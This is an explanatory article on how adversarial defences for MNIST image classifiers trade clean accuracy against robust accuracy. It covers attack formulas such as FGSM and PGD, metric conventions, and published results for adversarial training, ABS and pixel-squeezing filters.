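# The clean-accuracy cost of adversarial defences on MNIST, and how it is reported with robustness

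## What do clean accuracy and robust accuracy measure?

An image classifier assigns each image one label from a fixed list. An attacker can often make it choose the wrong label by changing an image so slightly that a person would still read it the same way. Researchers call the changed image an adversarial example and have proposed many defences against it. A defence can make the classifier less accurate on unaltered images, so testing one requires two measures. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that it still labels correctly when an attacker may alter each one within a stated limit.

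Researchers often take both measurements on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, provides 60,000 images for training a classifier and 10,000 for testing it. Each image shows one digit from 0 to 9 and is 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 in all. Each pixel has a grey level from 0 to 255 (ink), which work on attacks usually rescales to between 0 and 1. The digits come from two collections of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), one written by Census Bureau employees and the other by high-school students, whose digits are harder to recognise. LeCun and colleagues therefore drew half of the training set and half of the test set from each collection. They also kept the writers of the test digits out of the training set. The first 5,000 test images are cleaner and easier than the last 5,000, so testing on only the first thousand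 is likely to overstate a classifier's accuracy.

On LeCun and colleagues' list of MNIST results, test error ranges from 12.0% for a linear classifier to 0.23% for a committee of 35 convolutional networks. The test set has 10,000 images, so each misclassified image adds 0.01 percentage points to the error.

### Why small changes can fool a classifier

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an input that would make a classifier mislabel it, and on MNIST they compared these changes with random noise. Crafted changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, reduced the accuracy of a linear classifier and a small neural network to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%.

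The direction of a change evidently matters far more than its size. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes this to the way small changes add up across pixels. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and sums the products into a score. If an attacker shifts each of n pixels by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, every shift pushes the score the same way. The score then moves by εmn, where m is the average absolute weight. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so with ε = 0.25 the score moves by 196 times the average absolute weight. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel. The paper argues that modern neural networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness.

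### The attacker's limits

Robustness means little without a statement of what the attacker may do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call this statement a threat model and divide it into goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the classifier completely, including its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows much less and may only be able to submit images and see the classifier's answers. Carlini and colleagues advise assuming in either case that the attacker knows how the defence works, because a method rarely stays secret.

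Capabilities come down to a perturbation budget, ε, the largest change the attacker may make to an image. There are several ways to measure a change, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define the usual three for an original image x and an altered image x′:

- ℓ0 is the number of pixels that differ.
- ℓ2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, √Σ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)².
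- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single pixel, max |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|.

Turning one pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1 on all three measures. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives an ℓ0 distance of 784, an ℓ2 distance of 8.4 and an ℓ∞ distance of 0.3, so a budget can be interpreted only if its measure is stated.

On MNIST the usual budget is 0.3 in ℓ∞, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used for both training and testing in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. It lets an attacker change each pixel by about 76 of the 255 grey levels, which is large by the standards of colour photographs. It is tolerable on MNIST because nearly every pixel is either ink or blank paper, and people can still read the digit. The budget could not be much larger because, as Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any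 image into a uniform grey square.

### Two standard attacks

Most attacks on neural networks use the gradient of the loss. The loss L(x, y) grows as the classifier assigns a lower probability to the correct label y for image x. Its gradient, ∇ₓL, shows for each pixel whether making it lighter or darker would raise the loss.

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step and spends the whole budget on it:

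x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) gave a simple MNIST classifier an error rate of 99.9% at ε = 0.25. After ordinary training, Mądry and colleagues' convolutional network labelled 99.2% of the unaltered test images correctly, but only 6.4% under FGSM at ε = 0.3.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the idea in small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

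xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + s · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

Here s is the step size, and Π moves any pixel that differs from its original value by more than ε back to the limit. Mądry and colleagues start from a random point within the budget and take 40 steps of 0.01. (They write the step size as α, which has a different meaning below.) PGD is generally the stronger attack because the gradient at the original image is reliable only near that image, and a single long step can overshoot that region.

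### Defences and adaptive attacks

Three families of defence recur in work on MNIST. An input transformation, such as blurring, alters the image before classification to remove the attacker's changes. An ensemble defence combines the outputs of several classifiers, so fooling one of them may not be enough to change the final prediction. Adversarial training trains the classifier on attacked images with their correct labels.

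FGSM and PGD need a usable gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and some defences spoil this gradient without removing the adversarial examples. For example, if a filter rounds every pixel to black or white, a tiny change to a pixel almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show the attacker which way to change the pixel. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the particular defence, avoids this problem. The attacker runs the filter as usual to get the label, then computes the gradient as if the filter had left the image unchanged. If a defence alters images at random, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws.

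Both techniques appear in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), in which Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked thirteen published defences, including ensembles and input transformations. Almost all of the papers proposing these defences had already included adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues still reduced the accuracy of every defence to well below the published figure.

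### The symbols

Mahmood, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *Buffer Zone based Defense against Adversarial Examples in Image Classification*, set out a compact notation. The clean accuracy of the undefended baseline is p, and the clean accuracy of the defended classifier is p_d. The clean-accuracy cost is the difference between them:

γ = p − p_d

The baseline has to be the same classifier, trained and tested the same way, without the defence. Goodfellow and colleagues' early experiments show how the choice of baseline changes γ. Adversarial training with FGSM cut their network's test error from 0.94% to 0.84%, so γ was −0.10 points, an improvement in clean accuracy. They then enlarged the network and changed the rule for when to stop training. The larger network had an error of 1.14% without adversarial training and averaged 0.78% with it, so γ is −0.36 points if the baseline is the larger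 network and −0.16 if it is the smaller one. Negative values of γ are the exception, however, and NIST (2025) describes adversarial training as usually lowering accuracy on clean data.

The attack success rate, α, is the share of images the defended classifier first labels correctly that the attack then makes it mislabel. Images it already gets wrong do not enter into α at all. Since a share p_d of the test images is right before the attack, and a share 1 − α of those survives it, robust accuracy is

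r = p_d(1 − α)

A prediction is "correct" here if it matches the true label of the original image. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) lists two other conventions. One counts an attack as successful if it changes the classifier's prediction, and the other if the prediction is wrong for the altered image. All three conventions give nearly the same results when the classifier is accurate and the changes are too small to turn one digit into another.

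Some defences can abstain, or refuse to label an image, so measuring their accuracy requires a further rule for counting refusals. Mahmood and colleagues count a refusal on an attacked image as a success for the defence, so their accuracy under attack includes images that received no digit label.

### Why r has a ceiling, and why measurements overstate it

An image counts towards r only if the classifier labels it correctly under every change within the budget, including no change at all. Every image that counts towards r therefore also counts towards p_d, so r cannot exceed p_d. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) plots an MNIST classifier's accuracy under FGSM and PGD at seven budgets from 0 to 0.3. At a budget of 0, the accuracy under attack is the clean accuracy.

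An evaluator who attacks all 10,000 images and counts the right answers can get an accuracy slightly above p_d(1 − α), because an attack sometimes pushes a misclassified image onto the right label. If this happens to a share β of the misclassified images, the measured accuracy is p_d(1 − α) + (1 − p_d)β. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that this effect made estimates of α from the fall in accuracy 3.09 percentage points too low on average across 36 models and 19 attacks. On MNIST the error is small, because the extra term cannot exceed one percentage point when p_d is 99%.

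A larger error comes from the attack. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) defines robust accuracy as the share of images for which no successful change exists within the budget. Evaluators can rarely check every possible change, so they run attacks and count the images on which the attacks fail. A stronger attack might succeed on some of those images, so the measured r is an upper bound on the true r. A mathematical proof can give a lower bound, but Carlini and Wagner note that proofs are much harder to carry out in practice.

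The bound can vary widely with the attack, as Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network shows. Its clean accuracy was 98.8%. At ε = 0.3, it scored 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 random restarts. The implied α tripled from 3.2% to 9.6% with no change to the network. Step size can matter too. PGD in *Evasion Attacks* takes 20 steps of 0.01, so unless it starts from a random point, it can move a pixel by at most 0.2, which leaves a third of the largest budget unused.

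### A worked example

Suppose a classifier labels 9,940 of the 10,000 test images correctly without a defence and 9,900 with one. Under attack, the defended classifier still labels 8,910 of those 9,900 correctly. These numbers are invented but resemble Mądry and colleagues' results.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline clean accuracy, p | 9,940 / 10,000 | 99.40% |
| Defended clean accuracy, p_d | 9,900 / 10,000 | 99.00% |
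| Clean-accuracy cost, γ | 99.40 − 99.00 | 0.40 points |
| Attack success rate, α | (9,900 − 8,910) / 9,900 | 10.00% |
| Robust accuracy, r | 8,910 / 10,000 | 89.10% |

The formula agrees with the direct count: 0.99 × 0.90 = 0.891.

According to Mahmood and colleagues, the literature calls 1 − α "defense accuracy". In this example it is 90%, which is 0.9 points higher than r because it leaves out the 100 images that the defended classifier gets wrong before any attack. The difference is always (1 − α)(1 − p_d), so it grows with the number of ordinary images a defence gets wrong. Both denominators have proper uses, but confusing the two figures causes problems. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) computes robust accuracy over all test inputs, but it studies how PGD moves an image only for images the model labels correctly beforehand, since there is no point in tracing an attack on an image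 that is already misclassified.

The loss of clean accuracy is modest in recent results. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that an MNIST network has 99.36% clean accuracy after ordinary training and 98.71% after adversarial training, a drop (γ) of 0.65 percentage points. The adversarially trained network has 93.86% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD, so the attack succeeds on about 4.9% of the images that the network otherwise classifies correctly (α). Reporting 1 − α as robust accuracy would therefore give 95.1% instead of 93.9%.

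A failed defence can widen the gap between 1 − α and r to about 90 percentage points. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks ended up giving the same answer to every image. No attack can change that answer, so α is zero and 1 − α is 100%. But r is only about 10%, because the ten digits appear in roughly equal numbers.

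## Why is MNIST used for these comparisons, and what does it hide?

Researchers use MNIST mainly because training on it is fast. A small convolutional network takes minutes on an ordinary computer. The network in *Evasion Attacks* labelled 98.63% of the test images correctly after only two passes through the training images. Mu and Gilmer (2019), in *MNIST-C*, note that small datasets remain important for prototyping, when researchers want to try many versions of an idea quickly.

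Speed matters even more for attacks than for training. PGD with 100 steps and 50 random restarts computes the gradient 5,000 times for each image, or 50 million times for the whole test set. This is feasible on a small network, as are mathematical proofs of robustness, which become impractical for large networks. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) examines an MNIST network whose designers had proved that its robust accuracy was at least 87% at ε = 0.4.

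MNIST also has a long record of attacks on a single defence. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) released an adversarially trained MNIST network and ranked attacks on it on a public leaderboard. In November 2017 the best attack left the network with 89.62% accuracy at ε = 0.3. Twelve later entries brought this down to 88.00% by August 2021, and the leaderboard closed to submissions in May 2022. Nearly four years of new attacks lowered accuracy by only 1.62 points, so 88% is an unusually well-tested upper bound on the network's robust accuracy at this ε.

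Finally, undefended networks exceed 99%, so a loss is easy to see. If a classifier makes 80 errors on the test set and a defence adds 50, the errors rise by more than half. The same 50 would hardly show on a dataset where the classifier already made 2,000 errors. (Sampling error still limits how small a difference anyone can trust.)

Papers from 2026 use MNIST for several purposes:

- *Evasion Attacks* uses it for teaching, as a demonstration that students can reproduce.
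- *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* uses it to test a cheaper form of adversarial training. Attacking only 30% of each batch of training images gave 98.89% clean accuracy and 93.74% under PGD, almost the same as attacking every image.
- *QShield* (2026) uses it as the easiest of three tests for networks that combine ordinary layers with quantum circuits.
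- *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (2026) uses it beside three harder datasets. Clean accuracy was 99.49% on MNIST, 93.42% on photographed house numbers, 86.20% on CIFAR-10 and 61.09% on CIFAR-100.

CIFAR-10, the usual next step after MNIST, consists of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, of ten kinds of object. CIFAR-100 has photographs of the same size in 100 classes.

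### Why the cost looks small

Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, and adversarial training exploits this. Mądry and colleagues discovered as much when they inspected the weights of their robust network. Its first layer has 32 filters, each able to combine neighbouring pixels. After adversarial training the network used only three of them, and each of the three had a single non-zero weight, so it responded to one pixel at a time. For a pixel of value x, such a filter computes

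max(0, ax − b)

where a and b are constants. The output is zero unless x exceeds the threshold b/a. At ε = 0.3 an attacker can raise a blank pixel from 0 to 0.3 at most, so any threshold above 0.3 erases the change completely. An ink pixel falls from 1 to 0.7 at worst and still passes a threshold below 0.7. The first layer therefore turns the image into three thresholded copies, and the rest of the network works from those.

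Thresholding lowers clean accuracy only slightly on MNIST because few of its pixels have intermediate values, whereas in a photograph those values carry much of the picture. Thresholding is only part of the defence. When Mądry and colleagues built the features they had found into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image.

Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, use an example to show how the distribution of images can affect robustness without affecting clean accuracy. Suppose that images have d pixels and that every pixel value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. One task is to tell whether the first pixel exceeds 0.5, and another is to tell whether the average of all the pixels does. Clean accuracy can be 100% on both. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to ε succeeds on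 the first task only if the first pixel lies within ε of 0.5, which happens in a fraction 2ε of images. On the second task, the attacker can shift all the pixels together, and because the averages of random images cluster tightly around 0.5, this succeeds on at least 1 − 1/(4dε²) of images. With 784 pixels and ε = 0.1, the attacker succeeds on 20% of images in the first task and at least 96.8% in the second.

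Ding and colleagues then altered real datasets while keeping the objects recognisable. They smoothed the digits of MNIST to create more grey pixels, and pushed the pixel values of CIFAR-10 towards 0 and 1. Ordinary training reached similar clean accuracy on all versions of a dataset, but adversarial training reached very different robust accuracies. They also rounded every MNIST pixel to 0 or 1 and trained a network with a method that proves a minimum robust accuracy. It guaranteed 97.00% robust accuracy, with 97.65% clean accuracy. On the original MNIST images the same method could guarantee only 62.30%, so even MNIST's few grey pixels make a robust network much harder to certify.

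A second reason that defences lose little clean accuracy on MNIST is that its classes are far apart. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the ℓ∞ distance between each training image and the nearest one with a different label. The smallest distance was 0.737 on MNIST and 0.212 on CIFAR-10. At the usual MNIST budget of ε = 0.3, an attacker can turn two images into the same image only if they are within 2ε = 0.6 of each other. No two MNIST training images with different labels are that close, so classifying one robustly never requires misclassifying another.

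Other datasets in the same format lack this margin. Fashion-MNIST replaces the digits with grey images of clothing, also 28 by 28 pixels. In samples of 10,000 images, *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) gives a smallest ℓ∞ distance of 0.88 for MNIST and 0.36 for Fashion-MNIST. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 could therefore make some pairs of garments identical by altering both images. MNIST's advantage also depends on the distance measure. In ℓ2, its closest pair is 3.03 apart, compared with 3.61 for CIFAR-10.

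The distance between classes cannot fully explain how much defences reduce clean accuracy. The usual ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10 is only 0.031, so its classes are further apart relative to the budget than those of MNIST, yet defences reduce clean accuracy more on CIFAR-10. Mądry and colleagues' method lowered it by 0.4 points on MNIST but by 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, from 95.2% to 87.3%.

Part of that contrast arises because accuracy on MNIST is already close to 100%. A network with 99.2% accuracy gets few images right by a narrow margin, so a defence can turn few correct answers into errors. The two results look less different when compared by error rate, which grew by a factor of 1.5 on MNIST and 2.6 on CIFAR-10, whereas the drops in accuracy, in percentage points, differ by a factor of about 20.

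### Defences that work only on MNIST

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten methods for detecting attacked images. Several seemed to work on MNIST when the attacker did not know about them, but an attacker who knew which method was in use could evade any of the ten.

One of these methods, kernel density estimation, checks whether an image produces activity in the network's last hidden layer similar to that of training images with the same label. It detected attacks on MNIST but could not work on CIFAR-10, where 80% of the attacked images looked more typical than the originals. Another method used principal component analysis, which rewrites an image as a weighted sum of patterns. Attacked MNIST images had unusual weights on the patterns that matter least in ordinary images. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the border of the image,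 where ordinary digits have blank pixels and attacked ones usually have faint marks. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no blank border.

Two networks trained to recognise attacks caught at least 98% of attacked MNIST images. On CIFAR-10, catching 70% of attacked images meant raising false alarms on 40% of ordinary ones. A classifier that abstained at every alarm would leave those ordinary images unlabelled, a loss of clean accuracy that would be hard to predict from the MNIST results.

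Carlini and Wagner concluded that testing on MNIST alone is not enough. They report that some defences whose designers had tested them only on MNIST "were unable to produce an accurate classifier on CIFAR". The one exception to the pattern was a detector that switches off random parts of the network and checks whether the answers agree. It caught 75% of attacks on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 when the attacker did not know about it.

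### The case that MNIST was unsolved

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) argued in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* that no defence had yet solved MNIST, which suggests the dataset was not simply too easy. They would consider it solved when a model reached at least 99% clean accuracy and could be fooled only by images that also looked ambiguous to people. Mądry and colleagues' network, then the strongest defence, fell short because small changes measured in ℓ2 or ℓ0 still fooled it, and the changed images made little sense to people.

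Their own model, ABS (analysis by synthesis), has a separate network for each of the ten digits, trained to generate images of that digit from a short list of numbers. To classify an image, ABS searches for the list that best reproduces it with each network, trying 8,000 random lists per digit and refining the best one in 50 steps. It then picks the digit whose network reproduces the image best, with a penalty for implausible lists. A variant, Binary ABS, first rounds each pixel to 0 or 1.

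Schott and colleagues attacked each model in many ways and counted an image as correct only if every attack failed:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | ℓ2, ε = 1.5 | ℓ∞, ε = 0.3 | ℓ0, ε = 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 99.1% | 8% | 0% | 19% |
| Network with rounded pixels | 98.5% | 3% | 64% | 38% |
| Adversarially trained network | 98.8% | 35% | 88% | 0% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 80% | 8% | 78% |
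| Binary ABS | 99.0% | 39% | 77% | 82% |

The clean accuracies lie within 0.6 points of each other, while the robust accuracies range from 0% to 88%, so clean accuracy on MNIST is almost no help in judging which defence is better. A single measure of robustness is not enough either, because the adversarially trained network has the best score in ℓ∞ and the worst in ℓ0. The ℓ∞ result also depends on the budget. Schott and colleagues point out that the adversarially trained network was optimised for 0.3, and that a budget of 0.35 would strongly favour Binary ABS.

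Rounding the pixels raised the ℓ∞ score from 0% to 64% without adversarial training. This supports the view that much of the robustness on MNIST comes from its near-binary pixels.

Schott and colleagues' case has two weak points. The search inside ABS prevents an attacker from computing exact gradients, which may make the model look more robust than it is, although the team designed an attack specifically for it. A preliminary version also did poorly on photographs, reaching only 54% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

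### Ordinary corruptions

Mu and Gilmer built MNIST-C to test for failures that don't involve an attacker. It applies 15 corruptions to the test images, including blur, fog, rotation, a stripe and a change in brightness. They made each corruption strong enough to mislead a network but weak enough for a person to read the digit.

An undefended network's accuracy fell from 99.22% on the original images to an average of 91.21% across the corruptions. The accuracy of a network trained against PGD fell from 98.40% to 80.06%, and that of ABS from 98.99% to 82.46%. The gap between the undefended and PGD-trained networks grew from 0.82 points to 11.15. These two networks have different designs, so the defence may not account for all of the wider gap, but two other adversarially trained networks did about as badly.

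The results on individual corruptions suggest that thresholding explains the PGD-trained network's poor scores. Under increased brightness, the undefended network scored 97.32% and the PGD-trained network 44.64%. Under fog, they scored 91.68% and 65.21%. Both corruptions lighten the background, and a filter that treats every pixel above a fixed value as ink can no longer separate the background from the digit. Mu and Gilmer also attribute the poor results to thresholding, which works against small changes to each pixel but fails against larger ones. Adversarial training did help against one corruption, which reduced each digit to its outline. The PGD-trained network scored 79.76% on it and the undefended network 67.17%.

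### Changes that alter the digit itself

Robust accuracy is based on the assumption that no change within the budget turns one digit into another. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues tested this assumption on MNIST because it was the only image task on which networks had become strongly robust. For each of 100 random test images, they searched the training set for a similar image of a different digit, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of size. They then made the test image as similar to that training image as the budget allowed. They also altered 50 images by hand in an image editor. Forty people labelled the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

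At ε = 0.3, 21% of the automatic changes and 26% of the manual ones succeeded. At ε = 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%. People all gave the same label to 98 out of 100 unaltered digits.

These results limit how much robust accuracy is desirable. A classifier that labelled every altered image as people do would change its answer on at least the 21% of images that people read as a new digit. Robust accuracy counts only the original label as correct, so this classifier would score at most about 79% at ε = 0.3. Mądry and colleagues' network scores 88%, so it must keep the original label on some altered images that people read as a new digit.

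The human labels confirm this. On the images that people read as a new digit at ε = 0.3, an undefended network matched the human label 33% of the time, ABS 14%, and both Binary ABS and the adversarially trained network 0%. There were only about 21 such images, so the percentages are rough, but every defended model did worse than the undefended one. The network with the proven 87% at ε = 0.4 matched the human label on only 12% of the manually altered images. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the network keeps the original label even when people no longer read the image as that digit.

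This is consistent with the wide separation that Yang and colleagues measured, because they measured distances between images in the dataset, and MNIST contains only centred, tidied digits. Many readable digits that lie between those images never appear in it, so neither training nor clean accuracy penalises a network for getting them wrong.

Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, found the same trade-off in their own network. Adversarial training raised its accuracy under PGD from 0.0% to 88.9%, but lowered its accuracy on the manually altered images from 80.0% to 57.9%. Clean accuracy fell from 99.9% to 96.2%, a large drop for MNIST, though the baseline is suspiciously high because it exceeds the best result on LeCun and colleagues' list. Training on both PGD examples and digit-changing examples gave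 intermediate accuracies of 79.0% under PGD and 71.0% on the altered images, but clean accuracy did not recover and was 96.0%.

### Which conclusions transfer to harder data

A bad result on MNIST is usually informative. If a defence loses several points of clean accuracy on well-separated, nearly black-and-white digits, it is probably discarding information that a harder task would need even more. A defence that an attacker can break on MNIST is also unlikely to protect photographs, where thresholding doesn't help. But whether a failure carries over to other datasets depends on its cause. Mu and Gilmer note that adversarial training, which did badly on MNIST-C, improves accuracy on the corresponding corruptions of CIFAR-10.

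A small loss of clean accuracy on MNIST is weak evidence that a defence will lose little on other datasets. *QShield* compares several hybrid networks with an ordinary convolutional network on three datasets. The hybrids' clean accuracy was 0.09 to 0.94 points lower on MNIST, 0.11 to 4.43 points lower on CIFAR-10, and 1.26 to 4.89 points lower on OrganAMNIST, a set of abdominal organ scans. The scans are also grey images of 28 by 28 pixels, so the small size of MNIST images cannot explain why the hybrids lose so little accuracy on MNIST.

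The hybrids' robustness on MNIST also did not carry over reliably to CIFAR-10. An attack that Carlini and Wagner designed succeeded against them 10% to 19% of the time on MNIST and 67% to 73% of the time on CIFAR-10. Square Attack, which needs no gradients, succeeded less often on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

Adversarial defences can reduce clean accuracy much more on larger photographs. *VanillaBench* (2026) collects published robust models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a much larger and more varied set of photographs. The robust ImageNet models have clean accuracies between 50% and 84%, compared with 93.58% for the reference model, even though the attacks they are meant to resist can change each pixel by only 4 of the 255 levels. Some of that gap reflects differences in network design, but robust models were still substantially less accurate on clean images when *VanillaBench* compared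 them with ordinary models of the same or a similar design.

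## How much accuracy do fixed image filters cost?

A fixed filter is the simplest input transformation. It applies the same rule to every image and needs no training, so anyone can place it in front of an existing classifier. The common filters lower clean accuracy by about 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points on MNIST, but often by several points on photographs.

### Two common filters

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, tested bit-depth reduction and median smoothing, which have since become standard examples.

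Bit-depth reduction allows each pixel fewer possible values. The 256 grey levels of an MNIST pixel take 8 bits. To reduce it to i bits, the filter takes the pixel's value on a scale from 0 to 1 and follows three steps:

1. Multiply the value by 2^i − 1.
2. Round the result to the nearest whole number.
3. Divide by 2^i − 1.

Setting i to 4 leaves 16 levels, and setting it to 1 leaves two, so that every pixel becomes 0 or 1 depending on which side of 0.5 it lies.

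The 1-bit filter can erase a large change completely, but only if the pixel starts far enough from 0.5. Suppose an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.3:

| Original pixel | Filtered, no attack | Values the attacker can reach | Filtered, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 to 0.4 | always 0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.6 to 1 | always 1 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0 or 1 |

The filter makes the pixel at 0.4 more vulnerable. A change of just over 0.1 takes it across the cutoff, and the filter then enlarges that to a full change from blank to ink. At this budget, the vulnerable pixels are those between 0.2 and 0.8, which are rare on MNIST.

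Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of a small window of pixels. In Xu and colleagues' 2×2 version, the window contains the pixel and its neighbours above, to the left, and to the upper left. The filter takes the larger of the two middle values, so the output is the second-highest of the four. In the 3×3 version, the output is the fifth-highest of nine. At the border, the filter fills the window by mirroring the image.

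If pixels are either ink or blank, the 2×2 filter outputs ink when at least two of the four pixels are ink, and the 3×3 filter when at least five of the nine are. Both remove a single stray pixel. The 3×3 filter also erases a straight line one pixel wide, which fills only three of the nine pixels, but the 2×2 filter keeps the line because two of its four pixels are ink.

### Lost information and unfamiliar images

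A filter can lower clean accuracy by destroying information. If it turns a 4 and a 9 into the same image, no classifier can tell them apart. A filter can also lower accuracy by producing images unlike those the classifier was trained on. The 1-bit filter, for example, replaces the soft grey edge of a pen stroke with a jagged one. A network trained without jagged digits may misread some of them, even though the image still contains enough information to identify the digit.

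Retraining on filtered images can repair the second kind of loss but not the first. This makes it possible to estimate the two separately, using results from Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*. They measured clean accuracy without a filter (p), with a filter added to the existing network (p_d), and with the filter after retraining (call this p_r). The clean-accuracy cost then splits into two parts:

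γ = p − p_d = (p_r − p_d) + (p − p_r)

The first bracket is the loss that retraining repaired, and the second is what remained. Applied to Chen and colleagues' accuracies, the formula gives these costs in percentage points:

| Dataset and grey levels per channel | p | p_d | p_r | γ | Repaired | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 levels | 99.17% | 98.76% | 99.09% | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
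| Fashion-MNIST, 2 levels | 91.18% | 77.18% | 86.44% | 14.00 | 9.26 | 4.74 |
| CIFAR-10, 2 levels | 95.01% | 38.30% | 80.38% | 56.71 | 42.08 | 14.63 |
| CIFAR-10, 16 levels | 95.01% | 92.71% | 94.22% | 2.30 | 1.51 | 0.79 |
| Traffic signs, 2 levels | 97.35% | 61.91% | 68.70% | 35.44 | 6.79 | 28.65 |

On MNIST, retraining recovered about four fifths of a small loss, leaving a difference of eight test images. So most of the loss arose because the network had not been trained on filtered images, and the 1-bit filter removed very little information needed to classify the digits. The traffic signs show the opposite pattern. Many of those photographs are dark, and a cutoff at half brightness can turn much of a dark photograph black, removing detail that retraining cannot restore.

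The split is only an estimate. If a retrained network doesn't use all the information that remains, the last column overstates the information lost. Chen and colleagues also started retraining from the existing weights, so the retrained network had more total training than the baseline.

Software can also make it unclear whether a network was trained on filtered images. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes a library that automatically applies bit-depth reduction during both training and prediction, but median smoothing only during prediction. A user who trains and tests a network with each filter would therefore measure the accuracy lost to bit-depth reduction after training on filtered images, but the accuracy lost to median smoothing after training on unfiltered ones.

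Clean accuracy also does not reflect all the information a filter destroys. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) shows pairs of images that people read as different digits but that become identical once every pixel is set to 0 or 1. One image in each pair is an altered test image, so it is not in the ordinary test set and the filter's failure on it does not affect γ.

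### The feature-squeezing experiment

Xu and colleagues added each filter to a seven-layer convolutional network without retraining it. To measure accuracy under attack, they took the first 100 test images that the unfiltered network labelled correctly and attacked each in ten ways. The attacker had full access to the network but did not know about the filter.

| Filter | Clean accuracy | γ (points) | Errors per 10,000 | Mean accuracy under attack |
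|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.43% | – | 57 | 13.00% |
| 1-bit | 99.33% | 0.10 | 67 | 62.70% |
| 2×2 median | 99.28% | 0.15 | 72 | 48.10% |
| 3×3 median | 98.95% | 0.48 | 105 | 55.30% |

The 1-bit filter reduced accuracy on clean images the least and had the highest mean accuracy under attack, though a difference of 0.10 points may be too small to distinguish from chance. The 3×3 median filter nearly doubled the number of errors, which fits its tendency to erase thin strokes.

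The last column leaves out images that the unfiltered network got wrong, and the ten attacks do not all have the same budget, so it is not robust accuracy. The 100 images also come from the start of the test set, where the digits are easier.

The mean also depends on which attacks go into it. The 1-bit filter averaged 95% against the four ℓ∞ attacks, which make limited changes to many pixels, but only 25% against the four ℓ0 attacks, which make large changes to a few pixels. The 3×3 median averaged 41% against the ℓ∞ attacks and 72% against the ℓ0 attacks. If an attacker turns a blank pixel fully to ink, the 1-bit filter leaves it as ink, while a median filter removes it if it stands alone. With more ℓ0 attacks in the set, the 3×3 median would have had the higher mean.

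Xu and colleagues did not propose using any single filter as a defence, because an attacker who knows about the filter can exploit it. In their example, an image whose pixels are all 0.49 or 0.51 looks plain grey to a person, but the 1-bit filter can turn it into any black-and-white picture the attacker likes.

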